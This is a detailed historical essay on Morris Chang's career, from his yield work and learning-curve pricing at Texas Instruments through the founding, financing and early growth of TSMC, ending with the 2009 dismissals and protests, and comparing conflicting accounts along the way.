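# Morris Chang's career: Texas Instruments, the founding of TSMC and after

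## From MIT to the top of Texas Instruments' chip business, 1949–1985

Morris Chang, an engineer and executive born in Ningbo, China, in 1931, founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2025 it held 70.2% of the world market for such contract manufacturing, according to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026). It makes almost all of the world's advanced chips, according to an October 2026 New Yorker article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, excerpted in MIT News' *Computer Chips Are the Most Magnificent Things Humanity Has Ever Made*. Before TSMC, Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments (TI), a Dallas electronics company, and for part of that time ran the largest semiconductor business in the world. Much of what we know about those years comes from Chang's own accounts,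 which sometimes disagree, in interviews and in a two-volume autobiography in Chinese (1998 and 2024).

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch or amplifier, and a chip, or integrated circuit, joins many of them on one piece of semiconductor. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of semiconductor, usually silicon. A chip factory is called a fab. Yield is the share of manufactured devices that work. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry names by a length, such as 40 or 28 nanometres. During Chang's years at TI, the typical chip company was an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), which designs chips and makes them in its own fabs.

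### Education and Sylvania

Chang entered Harvard in 1949 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after a year because he thought more specialised training would get him a better job. He earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 1952 and a master's in 1953, according to the Computer History Museum's *Morris Chang*. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reports that he also wanted a doctorate but failed the qualifying exam twice.

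So in 1955 he went to work for Sylvania, a lighting and electronics company with a small transistor business, though he did not yet know what a transistor was. According to his autobiography, he had meant to join Ford, whose offer was a dollar a month lower. He asked Ford to match Sylvania's offer, was rudely refused over the telephone, and took the Sylvania job in anger.

Sylvania's workers assembled transistors by hand, one at a time. Chang suspected that the heat of welding was ruining them and devised a method that heated them less, which raised the yield. He also taught himself semiconductor physics, largely from William Shockley's textbook. By 1958 he had decided that Sylvania "wasn't going anywhere in semiconductors", as he put it in a 2007 *Oral History Interview* for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and he left for TI.

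### The IBM transistor line

TI put Chang in charge of a production line making transistors for the 7090, IBM's first major mainframe with transistor logic. Both companies were making the same four types of transistor. One type proved difficult to make, according to Wally Rhines, who joined TI in 1972 and worked under Chang. IBM accounted for about a fifth of TI's revenue, according to SemiWiki.

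IBM had designed the transistor and made it on a small pilot line, where about 5% of the devices worked. When TI used IBM's process, almost none worked, and the engineers joked that the yield was "zero and stable".

The problem was the recipe for the device, a diffused germanium transistor. The production line heated germanium so that an impurity, the dopant, spread into it and formed the transistor's layers. The middle layer, the base, had to be the right width, because too wide a base made the transistor amplify weakly and fail at high frequencies, while too narrow a base short-circuited it. Temperature, pressure, the choice of dopant and the thickness of the germanium all affected the result, and the equipment of 1958 was primitive. Chang calculated how fast the dopant would spread and how wide the base would be, adjusted the recipe, checked the result and adjusted it again. His advantage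 was that by then he knew enough device physics to guess well.

In the SEMI interview, the yield jumped one day from practically nothing to 25–30%, three months after Chang arrived. In the autobiography, it rose gradually, passed IBM's yield and ended above 30%. Commoncog's *Texas Instruments*, a business case study, gives 20% after about four months, twice IBM's yield, which would put IBM nearer 10% than 5%. Rhines confirms the outline, but he arrived 14 years later, so he was passing on company history. Nobody disputes that a line that had made almost all rejects became one of TI's successes.

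The higher yield made Chang's name because it sharply cut the cost of each good transistor. If every device started on the line costs the same, each good one costs that amount divided by the yield. Raising the yield from 5% to 30% therefore cuts the cost of a good transistor from that of 20 starts to that of about 3.3, a fall of five-sixths with no change in wages or materials. An increase of a few points saves far less on a mature line, where going from 90% to 95% cuts the unit cost by only about 5%.

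In the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), Chang told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, that the IBM job was "foundry work", since TI was manufacturing another company's design, though nobody used the phrase then. He said he had enjoyed such custom work far more than making commodity parts, and that the key to it was satisfying the customer.

### Stanford and general management

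TI made him a manager in germanium transistor development. He wanted to run research, and his superiors told him he would need a doctorate. In 1961 the company offered to send him to Stanford on full salary, with tuition paid. Chang and Rhines both give that year. SemiWiki gives 1963, but he finished the degree in early 1964 after two and a half years of study, so 1963 is too late.

When he came back, former colleagues had risen above him. Within months, though, the head of the semiconductor business gave him a product department with more than 2,000 people, and he never began the research career. He completed another profitable germanium transistor for IBM, then ran silicon transistors for about a year, during which he set up a factory in Canada to reach the market there. In 1966 or early 1967 (his accounts differ) he took over integrated circuits.

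That department was struggling. Jack Kilby had invented an integrated circuit at TI in 1958, but according to Rhines, TI lost its lead when its rival Fairchild developed the planar process soon afterwards. Standard chips were becoming a commodity, and prices were dropping. Chang pushed TI towards "medium-scale integration", chips with more transistors, which few competitors could make. He also opened a second fab in Houston to improve yields, which were below 20%. The Houston fab soon reached 40%, and the Dallas fab, now competing with it, improved too.

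### Learning-curve pricing

Chang's best-known work at TI concerned prices. It rested on the learning curve, also called the experience curve: the observation that unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time a manufacturer's cumulative output doubles. In symbols,

C(n) = C(1)·n^(−b),

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how steep the fall is. Analysts usually name a curve by the share of cost that remains after a doubling. On an 80% curve, b is about 0.32, and a chip that costs $10 at some point costs $8 when cumulative output has doubled, $6.40 after another doubling and $5.12 after a third. Three doublings have cut the cost to about 51%.

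Costs fall with each doubling of total output, however long that takes. A company that sells twice as fast lowers its costs sooner, and one that has made more than its rivals can have lower costs even with the same machines. In chips, much of the saving comes from better yield, the share of chips that work. A new line produces mostly rejects, and engineers need a steady flow of wafers to find out why.

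Chipmakers usually charged a high price early to recover the cost of the plant. According to Commoncog, Chang objected that high prices limit orders, which leaves the production line partly idle and slows learning. TI instead priced a new chip low, sometimes below what it then cost to make, and won enough orders to fill the line. Running the line full raised yield and lowered unit cost, which let TI cut the price again. Competitors had to match the price, but they had made fewer units and so had higher costs.

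TI then lowered its prices automatically every quarter, "even when the market did not demand lower price", as Chang told SEMI. Many people thought this foolish, since customers were willing to pay the old price and each cut gave up revenue. Chang argued that lower prices increased volume, which gave TI a lasting cost advantage.

In a 2021 interview that Commoncog quotes, Chang said TI kept cutting prices in 1974 on TTL, the standard family of logic chips, to "sow despair in the minds of my opponents". TI held nearly half the TTL market. Chip companies looked for profit margins above 50%, he explained, and if even TI earned only 40% at the lowest price, the others would know they had to leave the market.

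To see how the threat works, suppose TI sells a chip for $1.00 that costs it 60 cents to make. A competitor on the same 80% curve, with a fifth of TI's cumulative output, has unit costs about 1.7 times as high, or just over a dollar, so it loses money at a price that gives TI a 40% margin.

By Chang's account, TI's share of the market "just kept expanding", and its integrated circuit business became the largest and most profitable in the world. It is hard to say how much of this was due to pricing, since Chang called the new products and medium-scale integration just as important. Accounts of the pricing policy also differ. According to a Stanford Engineering profile of Chang, TI squeezed out competitors with low prices and then raised them to collect its profit. Chang says that prices kept falling and that the profit came from costs falling as well. His version fits the curve better and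 explains why a customer might welcome the policy.

Chang has also credited the idea to different sources. In 2007 he named the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a very small firm when it worked with TI. In late 2024 he told the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly that he had learned the experience curve from Bill Bain. An editor's note in the English version, TVBS News' *Morris Chang on his legacy, TSMC journey and semiconductors*, wrongly attributes the idea to Bain & Company. In Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), a podcast interview, Chang explains that BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, brought Bain, who then worked for BCG, to Dallas in about 1970 to present the theory to TI's chief executive, Mark Shepherd. Bain spent about three days a week at TI for about two years, in an office near Chang's, going through the company's costs and prices, and only afterwards left BCG to start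 his own firm. Both credits therefore refer to the same project. Chang claims only to have helped refine the theory until a semiconductor company could use it.

He later added a condition, saying at MIT in 2023 that the curve works only "when you have a common location", according to MIT News' *Morris Chang ’52, SM ’53 describes the secrets of semiconductor success*. On this view, experience gained at one fab does not automatically carry over to another an ocean away.

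### Decline at Texas Instruments

In 1972 TI promoted Chang to group vice president in charge of all its semiconductors. TI led in bipolar chips, but the industry was moving to MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor), a different kind of transistor that suited dense memory chips and microprocessors. According to Chang's 2007 account, TI caught up with its competitors in MOS and even overtook them, mainly through calculator chips and memory.

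Rhines, who worked on the memory chips, gives a less flattering account. TI ran three programmes to match Intel's 1K DRAM (a memory chip holding about a thousand bits), but had a part fit for production only when it was too late. Its own 4K design then lost out to one from Mostek, a company founded by former TI employees. TI decided to copy the Mostek chip, which was legal at the time, and chose Rhines to lead the team. A senior colleague expected the copy to fail, because a DRAM's sensitive analog circuits depend on the exact manufacturing process, and advised him to start on his résumé. The copy worked because Mostek's founders had taken TI's process with them when they left. TI later copied the 16K chip in the same way. In the autobiography Chang admits that his own 16K project failed, and says that his superiors had set up the copying project in parallel, outside his control. Rhines does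 grant that TI initially handled the move to MOS better than Fairchild or Motorola, which partly supports Chang's claim, but by the later 1970s TI was following its competitors.

Chang was also losing arguments over resources. TI built most of its own manufacturing equipment. He thought outside suppliers made better machines and that TI should put the effort into product development, but the company overruled him. Research and development received 4.8% of semiconductor revenue, and he told Acquired that he repeatedly asked for 5.5% but never got it. His immediate superior, Fred Bucy, had no background in semiconductors. Bucy chose to put a new fab in Lubbock, in west Texas, when Chang already found it hard to attract engineers so far from Silicon Valley.

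A sharper conflict arose when chips were scarce and Chang's superior ordered him to supply TI's own product divisions first. Chang refused and divided the output between those divisions and outside customers. Some customers later sued TI for favouring itself, and by Chang's account the company won only because he had disobeyed.

Chang dates the break to 1976, when he says the chief executive's attitude to him suddenly changed. He moved to the consumer products group in 1977 or 1978. His autobiography says he asked for the transfer, but in the SEMI interview he says the company moved him because its consumer business was in trouble. Both accounts may be true, but they give different impressions of how much standing he had already lost.

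The consumer group sold simple calculators, scientific calculators and digital watches, and only the scientific calculators made money. It had also been cutting prices, with much worse results. A calculator price war contributed to TI's $16 million loss in the second quarter of 1975. TI launched a watch at $19.95 in 1976 and cut it to $9.95 little more than a year later. In 1978, Commoncog reports, Commodore undercut that with a $7.95 watch, which had a liquid-crystal display that stayed on all the time. High volume had lowered TI's costs, but its watches had glowing LED displays, which buyers were abandoning. The strategy was in place before Chang arrived, but he now had to rescue it.

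He had one success, Speak & Spell (1978), an electronic toy that taught spelling with a synthetic voice. Its speech chips were difficult to design, so cheap imitators could not copy it, though its profits were modest. The TI-99/4, a home computer released in 1979, sold fewer than 20,000 units. Chang had thought the computer a mistake, but as head of the group he took the blame. In 1981 TI closed the watch business and made him director of quality and productivity, a staff post with less standing and a smaller bonus. He has described this ever since as being "put out to pasture".

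He hesitated for two years. The only promotion left for him had been to chief executive, and he now saw no chance of getting it. In 1983, at 52, he resigned without another job.

### General Instrument and "TexaSemi"

Chang quickly received job offers and chose to become president and chief operating officer of General Instrument, a large electronics company in New York. He expected to build up its existing businesses, as TI would have done, but General Instrument bought companies, improved them and sold them.

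Chang told SEMI in 2007 that he "decided to leave again" after a little more than a year at General Instrument. In his later autobiography, he writes that the chief executive asked him to resign. The later account is less flattering, which is a reason to believe it. It also fits his recollection to Acquired that an entrepreneur planning a chip company without a fab visited him in his final months at General Instrument, when he did not yet know he was leaving. In 1985 he moved to Taiwan to head its state-backed industrial research institute.

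Chang told Global Views in 2024 that if he had become TI's chief executive, he could have started a business like TSMC in Texas, under the name "TexaSemi". According to TVBS News, he also said in the same answer that as head of TI he would have invested in TSMC, as the Dutch company Philips did. These accounts differ, because in the second TI only buys a share of a business that someone else founded.

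Some evidence supports the bolder version. Chang had liked manufacturing to other people's designs since the IBM line, and he had risked his position to treat outside customers fairly. But in 2007 he explained the foundry plan by saying that Taiwan had little strength in chip design, sales or intellectual property, and possibly some in manufacturing, so a company that only manufactured was the least bad choice. TI had all of those strengths, so the same reasoning would have led the head of TI to a different plan. While still at TI, Chang had also noticed that factories in Asia got better yields than American ones.

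TI had plausible reasons to pass Chang over. By the early 1980s he had a superb record in bipolar chips, but his record also included a failed memory project, a loss-making consumer group and a long quarrel with his superiors. He inherited some of those losses, and his judgement on equipment looks right. Still, the next company to give him a senior job parted with him after about a year.

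## The plan, the money and the first customers of TSMC, 1985–1991

In August 1985, Chang joined the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), an applied research body that the Taiwanese state had founded in 1973. ITRI acquired industrial technology, often from abroad, and passed it on to local companies. When Chang arrived, it had been working on chips for about a decade.

### ITRI and the RCA licence

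Taiwan's chip programme began over breakfast in a Taipei soy-milk shop in February 1974, according to *발전국가(developmental state)를 넘어선 국가-기업 관계* (Son, 2023), a Korean study of TSMC's founding. Pan Wen-yuan, a researcher at the American electronics company RCA, told the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, that the project would take four years and $10 million, and Sun agreed on the spot. In 1976 ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from RCA, which was leaving the business. RCA trained 30 to 40 Taiwanese engineers while ITRI built a demonstration factory at home.

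One of the trainees was Robert Tsao, who later ran Taiwan's first chip company. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), he recalled that RCA would guarantee the yield only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used. But Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases. Tsao avoided the bidding by ordering through a state agency in New York, and the authorities investigated him for almost a year.

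RCA's process was already old. Its smallest features measured about 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), when American leaders had reached 3, according to the Taiwanese publication Business Next. ITRI's yield reached 81% by December 1977. Business Next adds that this matched the yield at RCA's own factory, so the 17% that RCA had reportedly guaranteed must have been very cautious. Tsao attributed the result to new machines, a low target and engineers with Princeton doctorates doing factory work. A high yield on an old process is also weaker evidence of manufacturing skill than the same yield on a new one.

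ITRI was falling further behind the industry leaders. Chang told SEMI that RCA's technology was about a generation behind theirs when Taiwan licensed it, and that the gap had grown to two and a half generations by 1987. ITRI could improve the process only on a laboratory scale, while Intel and TI had large businesses that drove them to improve theirs.

ITRI spun off its first chip company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), in 1980. UMC designed, made and sold simple chips for watches, toys and telephones. Robert Tsao became its general manager in 1982.

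### Who recruited Chang, and who wanted a chip company

Many books credit K. T. Li, a minister who did much to shape Taiwan's technology policy, with bringing Chang to Taiwan, but Son concludes that ITRI's chairman, Shu Shien-siu, recruited him without telling Li. Sun, by then premier, had already asked Chang in the early 1980s to come at once, but Chang would have lost stock options by leaving TI so soon. Li had known Chang since the 1960s. According to a lecture by Wu (2025), an economist at National Taiwan University, titled *台灣電子業的發展與台積電*, Chang contacted Li the day after resigning from TI in 1983 and got no reply.

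By 1985 Chang had his options but no job. Premier Sun had resigned after a stroke the year before, so his successor, Yu Kuo-hwa, appointed Chang. Chang told SEMI that he came because the premier wanted him to turn ITRI's research into economic gains for Taiwanese industry. Shu wanted a Taiwanese version of Bell Labs, the American laboratory that invented the transistor.

Within a few weeks of Chang's arrival, Li asked him to set up a new company. Li wanted a business plan in a week, then cut the deadline to four days. On 10 or 11 September 1985 (the sources differ by a day), Chang presented the plan to Yu, who agreed and told Li to bring the ministries together. The ministries met several times, the last time in July 1986.

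In a 2024 interview with TVBS News, Chang also named Yu as the person who wanted a chip company. Su Lai-shou, an official at the state development fund, told Son that Chang misremembered and that a team of officials had made the decision. The two accounts are compatible because Li asked for the plan, Yu approved it and the ministries worked out the terms. Chen Li-an, who headed the science council, opposed the plan.

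### A factory without products

Chang proposed a pure-play foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers and sells none of its own design. He reached the idea largely by elimination. Taiwan, he told SEMI in 2007, was weak in research, design, marketing and patents, so its only possible strength was manufacturing. After three decades in the industry, he knew how hard it was to compete with Intel, TI and Japanese chipmakers, even from a position of strength.

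A foundry could avoid most of the weaknesses. It needed no product designers, and its marketing was simpler than an IDM's. It also faced less risk of patent suits, because most disputes at the time were about circuit designs, which would belong to the customers.

Research was the one weakness this plan did not address. A foundry needs a process good enough for other companies' chips, and ITRI's was ageing. According to Wu, Chang meant to start with mature processes and move towards advanced ones. He would need outside help to reach the advanced ones.

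According to his autobiography, Chang found requests from three chip companies at the top of his predecessor's to-do list on his second day at ITRI, each asking for a fab. The companies were probably Quasel, Mosel and Vitelic, design companies founded by overseas Chinese engineers. Three fabs would cost more than $100 million, an enormous sum for ITRI, but ITRI existed to help such companies and could hardly refuse. Chang's answer was to build one fab that all three could use, along with anybody else who wanted chips made. One large fab would also build up output faster than three small ones, and so move down the learning curve sooner.

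Sharing a fab also made demand steadier. Tsao compared a chip factory to a hotel, which breaks even at perhaps 60% occupancy and keeps most of the revenue above that as profit. UMC had just experienced the risk of depending on one product. In 1983 Taiwan's telephone exports jumped from 4 million to 24 million sets, and UMC, which made a chip for the dialler, earned a large profit. Exports then fell to 6 million, and UMC's factory stood idle for almost half a year.

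Engineers already knew how to separate chip design from manufacturing. In the late 1970s Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway, a computer scientist, simplified the link between the two with design rules, which limit such things as how narrow a line on the chip may be and how close it may run to the next. A designer who follows the rules can draw a working chip without knowing the details of the manufacturing process. Chang had read Mead while at TI, and ITRI had consulted Mead in the early 1980s, before Chang arrived there.

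Chang had also met someone who was putting the idea into practice. Gordon Campbell, the entrepreneur who visited him at General Instrument, had first wanted $50 million to start a chip company. He soon came back and said he no longer needed the money because other companies would make his chips. His firm, Chips and Technologies, became one of the first fabless companies, which design and sell chips but have no fab.

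### The missing market

In 1985 there were hardly any fabless companies, so it was unclear who would buy the foundry's services. The obvious customers were the IDMs, but Chang conceded to SEMI that they would be poor ones. An IDM would send out work when its own fabs were full and take it back as soon as it had more capacity. It might also send out a product it no longer wanted to make, but such a product was probably losing money, and the foundry would take over the loss. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told Chang that the foundry was not one of his many good ideas.

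Chang replied that the foundry would create its own customers. At TI and General Instrument he had seen many designers who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a fab. If they could pay someone else to make their chips, they would leave, and their companies would give the foundry a stable and growing market. Chang says he "only hoped for it" and does not claim to have foreseen it. According to Li's memoirs, which Son cites, Chang warned Yu that the company would take ten years to start making money.

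### Robert Tsao's claim

Tsao says the idea was his. In 1984 the economics minister asked him to expand UMC into a business worth NT$10 billion. Tsao feared that UMC would fail if it spread its money over design, manufacturing, packaging and testing. He proposed investing in many small design houses and sending their chips to one factory that only did manufacturing. The ministry liked the plan, by his account, but Li told him to consult Chang, who was then at General Instrument.

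Tsao sent Chang the proposal and flew to New York to have dinner with him. After that he heard nothing from the ministry. He later found out that Chang had written to Li calling the project unworkable and saying that only memory chips would do well in Taiwan. Tsao told the Computer History Museum that someone had forwarded him the letter and he had read it.

Chang answered, according to Business Next, that he had had the idea since his days at TI and that both TI and Intel had turned it down. This is hard to reconcile with the SEMI interview, in which he said the idea "gelled" in the few days after Li's request. When he spoke of the rejections, he may have been thinking of 1985 and 1986, when he asked both companies to invest.

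Hu Ding-hua, who ran ITRI's electronics institute and had picked Tsao for UMC, confirms part of Tsao's story. He recalls that officials considered UMC's plan seriously but thought it would be easier to build a foundry from scratch than to convert an IDM. They also did not want UMC to become a state-backed monopoly. Tsao now makes the point about conversion himself, arguing that UMC sold its own chips and so would have been asking competitors to become its customers. He says he therefore proposed a separate manufacturing company, with UMC moving into design. Wu and Business Next describe a different plan, in which UMC itself would make chips for design houses with investment from UMC or subsidies from the state.

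On this evidence, Tsao probably took some form of foundry plan to the government before Chang did, and Chang had seen it. Neither man invented the idea, since Mead was writing about a "silicon press" in 1979. Under Chang's plan, the foundry would serve any customer, including companies in which it held no shares. If Tsao remembers the letter correctly, Chang changed his mind within about a year, and Campbell's visit may have contributed.

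The rivalry continued after TSMC opened. According to Tsao, TSMC accepted orders from everyone except UMC, because it did not want to help UMC grow. Chang was chairman of both companies until 1991, when Tsao and other UMC directors asked him to resign because the companies competed. UMC began becoming a pure-play foundry only in July 1995, according to UMC's *Our History*. Tsao and Chang have since made peace in public.

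### Raising the money

The state was willing to provide just under half the capital. But Yu insisted on a foreign partner with chip experience, Chang told TVBS News. Private investors would have thought the project too risky without one. Chang wrote to about a dozen companies. Intel, TI, Motorola, AMD, Panasonic and Sony all declined.

Only Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was interested. It paid $58 million for 27.5% of TSMC, according to Son and SemiWiki. It also supplied manufacturing technology and rights to its intellectual property, which gave TSMC some of the research that Taiwan lacked. In return, Philips received an option to raise its stake to about 41%.

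Chang said Philips invested because it wanted to expand its factories in Taiwan, where labour was cheap, and to win favour with the government, not because it believed in foundries. In March 2007, as Philips was leaving the chip business, it sold 3.4% of TSMC for $1.75 billion, the Taipei Times (2007) reported. That was about 30 times what it had paid for its entire original stake.

Taiwanese investors were reluctant too, so the government approached some of the island's wealthy families. Wang Yung-ching, head of the petrochemical company Formosa Plastics, eventually took 5%. According to Wu, who quotes the autobiography, Wang asked Chang why he had gone to the government instead of to him, and how much technology there could be in contract manufacturing. About a dozen local investors provided roughly a quarter of the money.

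Accounts of the total differ. Chang gives $145 million in his autobiography, but he said $220 million in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007). Jim Dykes, TSMC's first president, gave $193 million in a January 1988 speech quoted in McLellan's *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (2018). All three accounts give nearly the same shares.

| Account | Total | State | Philips | Private investors | Taiwan dollars per US dollar, if the total was NT$5.8 billion |
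|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang's autobiography | $145m | $70m | $40m | $35m | 40 |
| Dykes, 1988 | $193m | about $93m | about $54m | about $46m | 30 |
| Chang, 2007 | $220m | about $106m | about $59m | about $55m | 26 |

Most likely, these are one sum in Taiwan dollars, converted at different exchange rates. Wu gives that sum as NT$5.8 billion. When Chang was planning TSMC, a US dollar was worth about 40 Taiwan dollars, so the sum was worth $145 million. The Taiwan dollar then rose steeply, passing 30 to the US dollar in late 1987 and reaching about 26 by 1989, so the same sum was worth $193 million and then $220 million. This also explains why Philips's payment appears as both $40 million and $58 million. The $220 million figure could also be a mix-up, because Dykes gave the same price for TSMC's second fab.

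The investors paid in stages. According to TSMC's own chronology, the company had NT$1.3775 billion in paid-in capital when it opened in February 1987, just under a quarter of the total.

TSMC also received help that does not appear in these figures. It leased its first fab from ITRI and the economics ministry. Tsao says the fab had taken five years and $100 million to build. By his account, TSMC paid only $2 million for the lease and ITRI gave it a $7 million subsidy towards the cost, so TSMC had the fab free for three and a half years. These figures are consistent if the rent was $2 million a year. Tsao was a competitor with a grievance, but the lease itself is not in dispute. He adds that 500 to 600 trained people came with the fab. Y. P. Chin, an engineer who left ITRI for TSMC in 1987, is now TSMC's co-chief operating officer, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's co-COO left ITRI in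 1987 for a startup foundry*.

### Four uncertain years

Chang became chairman of TSMC but was still running ITRI, so he hired Dykes, the former head of General Electric's chip business, as president. He wanted someone with connections in America and Europe, because Taiwan's own market was too small. McLellan calls Dykes the chief executive for the first year or so, while SEMI's biography of Chang gives Chang that title from the start.

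In his 1988 speech to the investment bank Montgomery Securities, Dykes said that TSMC could make 10,000 six-inch wafers a month, with technology roughly two generations behind the best. TSMC was not allowed to have products of its own. When it had asked customers what they wanted, the most common answer was that a foundry should be their partner and not their competitor. Investors mostly wanted to know who needed all this capacity. Dykes listed five groups of customers, including "so-called fabless start-up companies".

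According to the autobiography, the first orders came from Taiwanese firms. Then, in late 1987, Intel visited unexpectedly. It wanted to move some older products to TSMC to free its own fabs for newer ones. Intel first ordered a trial run to check the yield, which met its requirements. It also made TSMC set up strict production controls, with quality checks, preventive maintenance and statistical process control, in which engineers track measurements from the line to catch a drift before it produces rejects. Intel then became TSMC's first American customer.

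Its approval showed other companies that TSMC could be trusted, and Motorola, TI and Philips followed. TSMC had higher yields on some products than the company sending the work. But these orders were what the sceptics had predicted. Chang himself told SEMI that they were "leftovers" and that TSMC did not grow very fast on them.

Chang was having less success at ITRI. He thought the institute was too academic and wanted industry to provide half its funding, so that researchers would work on what companies needed. He also wanted it to spin off more companies and to put its weakest employees on probation, although it had never dismissed anyone. His superiors rejected the funding plan, and the probation scheme lasted one year. He spun off several companies, but none looked like an obvious success at the time. Employees feared for their jobs, and he offended colleagues by asking questions during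 presentations, which was normal in America but rude in Taiwan.

Chang lost the fight as his supporters in government retired or moved on, and in 1988 he resigned as president of ITRI. It was his third resignation in five years, after TI and General Instrument, and he wondered whether he had reached his level of incompetence. He was 57 and wanted to work until at least 65, and he told TVBS News that TSMC was now his "sole option". He later served as ITRI's chairman until 1994.

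By then TSMC was taking in more cash than it spent, and Chang had persuaded a reluctant board to build a second fab. The first, a converted ITRI line, could make at most 13,000 wafers a month. The second was designed for 30,000, which would lower the cost per wafer. It was also the first fab in the world to carry its wafers in sealed pods to protect them from dust. TSMC bought lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer, from ASML, a little-tested Dutch company that had come out of Philips. Most chipmakers at the time used machines from Nikon or Canon.

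TSMC lost money in 1987 and 1990, and Chang has called the first four years "touch and go". Existing fabless companies mostly had their chips made in Japan, because they did not yet trust TSMC or its technology. A fabless company has good reason to be careful, since it gives the foundry its designs and depends on it for everything it sells. Taiwan's record on intellectual property probably made these companies more wary. Wu recounts that in 1968 the head of TI urged Li to protect intellectual property, and Li replied that imperialists used it to bully backward countries.

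The market that Chang had hoped for appeared in about 1991. Before then there were fewer than a hundred fabless companies in the world, most of them struggling. By 2007 he put the number at about a thousand. He told Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia was one of the later arrivals, that the fabless companies would not have started without TSMC. That is too strong for the earliest ones, such as Campbell's, which began before TSMC existed, but more plausible for the hundreds that followed. A Japanese chipmaker could take back its spare capacity whenever it needed it, while TSMC had no products of its own to put first.

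## Running TSMC and returning as chief executive, 1991–2018

Chang estimated that TSMC grew by more than 50% a year on average through the 1990s, once fabless companies began to appear in large numbers. Its revenue passed $1 billion in 1995. Customers usually wanted more wafers than it could make, so Chang had to decide how much capacity to build, who would pay for it and who would get it.

### How Chang ran the foundry

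Chang judged his fab managers by how many complaints customers made about them. At the Computer History Museum in 2007, he recalled a dinner with the head of a much larger company, who had hinted that he might enter the foundry business. Chang asked how he evaluated a fab manager. The man listed yield, productivity, monthly billings and about ten other measures, and Chang replied that he counted complaints. TSMC did not keep a separate profit-and-loss account for each fab. A manager whose bonus depends on output has reason to refuse small or urgent orders, which young fabless companies often need.

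TSMC reinvested its profits in new capacity and refused to share ownership of its fabs with customers. Some rival foundries typically gave each customer 15–20% of a fab's capacity in return for the same share of the investment. Chang thought this was a bad deal for both sides and used Nvidia as an example. Nvidia's revenue was $27 million in 1997 and, as Jensen Huang recalled, about $127 million the next year. If Nvidia had owned a fifth of a fab and filled that share in 1997, it would have needed almost the whole fab in 1998, but other customers would have owned the rest. TSMC could instead move capacity from shrinking customers to growing ones.

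TSMC carried the whole risk of building too much capacity, so it asked customers for deposits. Chang told his salespeople to warn customers that TSMC would "confiscate" the money if they did not take their wafers. In 2001, after the dot-com boom collapsed, TSMC's revenue fell by about a quarter and many customers no longer wanted the wafers they had reserved. TSMC let them use their deposits later, and Chang told Acquired that it never confiscated any.

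TSMC nearly failed to win Nvidia as a customer. In 1997 Nvidia was close to bankruptcy, and TSMC's San Jose office had not answered its enquiries, so Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote to Chang by post. The letter made Chang curious but also irritated him, because he had always told his salespeople not to neglect small customers. He was going to California the following week, and he telephoned Huang. Huang was arguing with his staff and shouted at them to be quiet because Morris Chang was calling. When they met, Huang said that his next chip would save Nvidia and make it a major customer, which to Chang meant at least $50 million of orders a year. Within two or three years Nvidia was one of TSMC's five largest customers.

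Chang also wanted TSMC to develop its own technology. In 1999 IBM invited TSMC to jointly develop the 130-nanometre node. Chang had expected the offer because the chip designer Qualcomm was moving its orders from IBM to TSMC, and he had concluded that IBM's chip business was in trouble. UMC accepted IBM's offer, but Chang refused because he thought TSMC would become IBM's junior partner and lose the ability to develop a process alone.

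The new node needed copper wiring and a better insulator around it. IBM chose an insulator that it spread on the wafer as a liquid. Shang-yi Chiang, TSMC's head of research, had so much trouble with a similar material on an earlier node that he refused to use another. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he recalls that IBM's insulator proved unreliable and that TSMC became the first company to ship wafers with the new wiring and insulation in volume, which he calls very lucky.

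In July 2005 Chang handed the chief executive job to Rick Tsai and stayed on as chairman. Tsai had started at TSMC as a deputy fab manager, and Chang had prepared him for the job by putting him in charge of a subsidiary and then of sales and marketing.

Tsai divided operations into two groups, one for advanced technology and one for older, "mainstream" technology. Chang disliked the idea. In 1996, when TSMC's president, Don Brooks, wanted to divide the company by fab, Chang had objected that the same customers used several fabs. The consulting firm McKinsey reached the same view after a two-month study that cost TSMC a couple of million dollars. Chang did not interfere with Tsai's plan, however, because he thought a chairman sometimes had to let a chief executive make his own mistakes.

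### The dismissals of 2009

At the end of October 2008, as the financial crisis spread, TSMC forecast that its quarterly revenue would fall by about 25%. Tsai promised to control costs and reduce capital spending, the Taipei Times reported. Revenue fell much further than forecast, from NT$93 billion in the third quarter of 2008 to about NT$39.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009, judging by the growth rate in Statementdog's transcript of TSMC's July 2009 investor call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2009).

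From December 2008, TSMC dismissed hundreds of employees with low performance ratings. Chang puts the number at 600 to 700, while the Taipei Times reported as many as 1,000. According to a journal article, *Labor-Management Controversy at TSMC*, the company removed the lowest-rated 5%. Chang recalls that the two operations groups alone had 17,000 to 18,000 employees. Five percent of that is 850 to 900, so his figure may be low.

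In March nearly 100 former employees protested outside Taiwan's labour council. A clerk with 16 years' service said managers had called people into a small room one by one, so nobody knew how many were leaving. Workers said managers had persuaded them to sign statements that they were leaving voluntarily, which could cost them unemployment benefit. One woman who lost her job while on maternity leave said she had been rated poorly because she took the leave.

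In April TSMC certified that more than 200 people had lost their jobs because of business conditions, and offered them extra severance pay as its "final decision". Protesters also went to Chang's home in Taipei. Sung and Shen's *Rick Tsai still heir to Morris Chang?* reported a sit-in there on 9 April. Chang remembers more than 100 protesters on one occasion, with 50 or 60 police officers. About a month later some 25 people spent the night in a nearby park. Chang's wife barely slept, and at six in the morning she went to the market and bought them breakfast.

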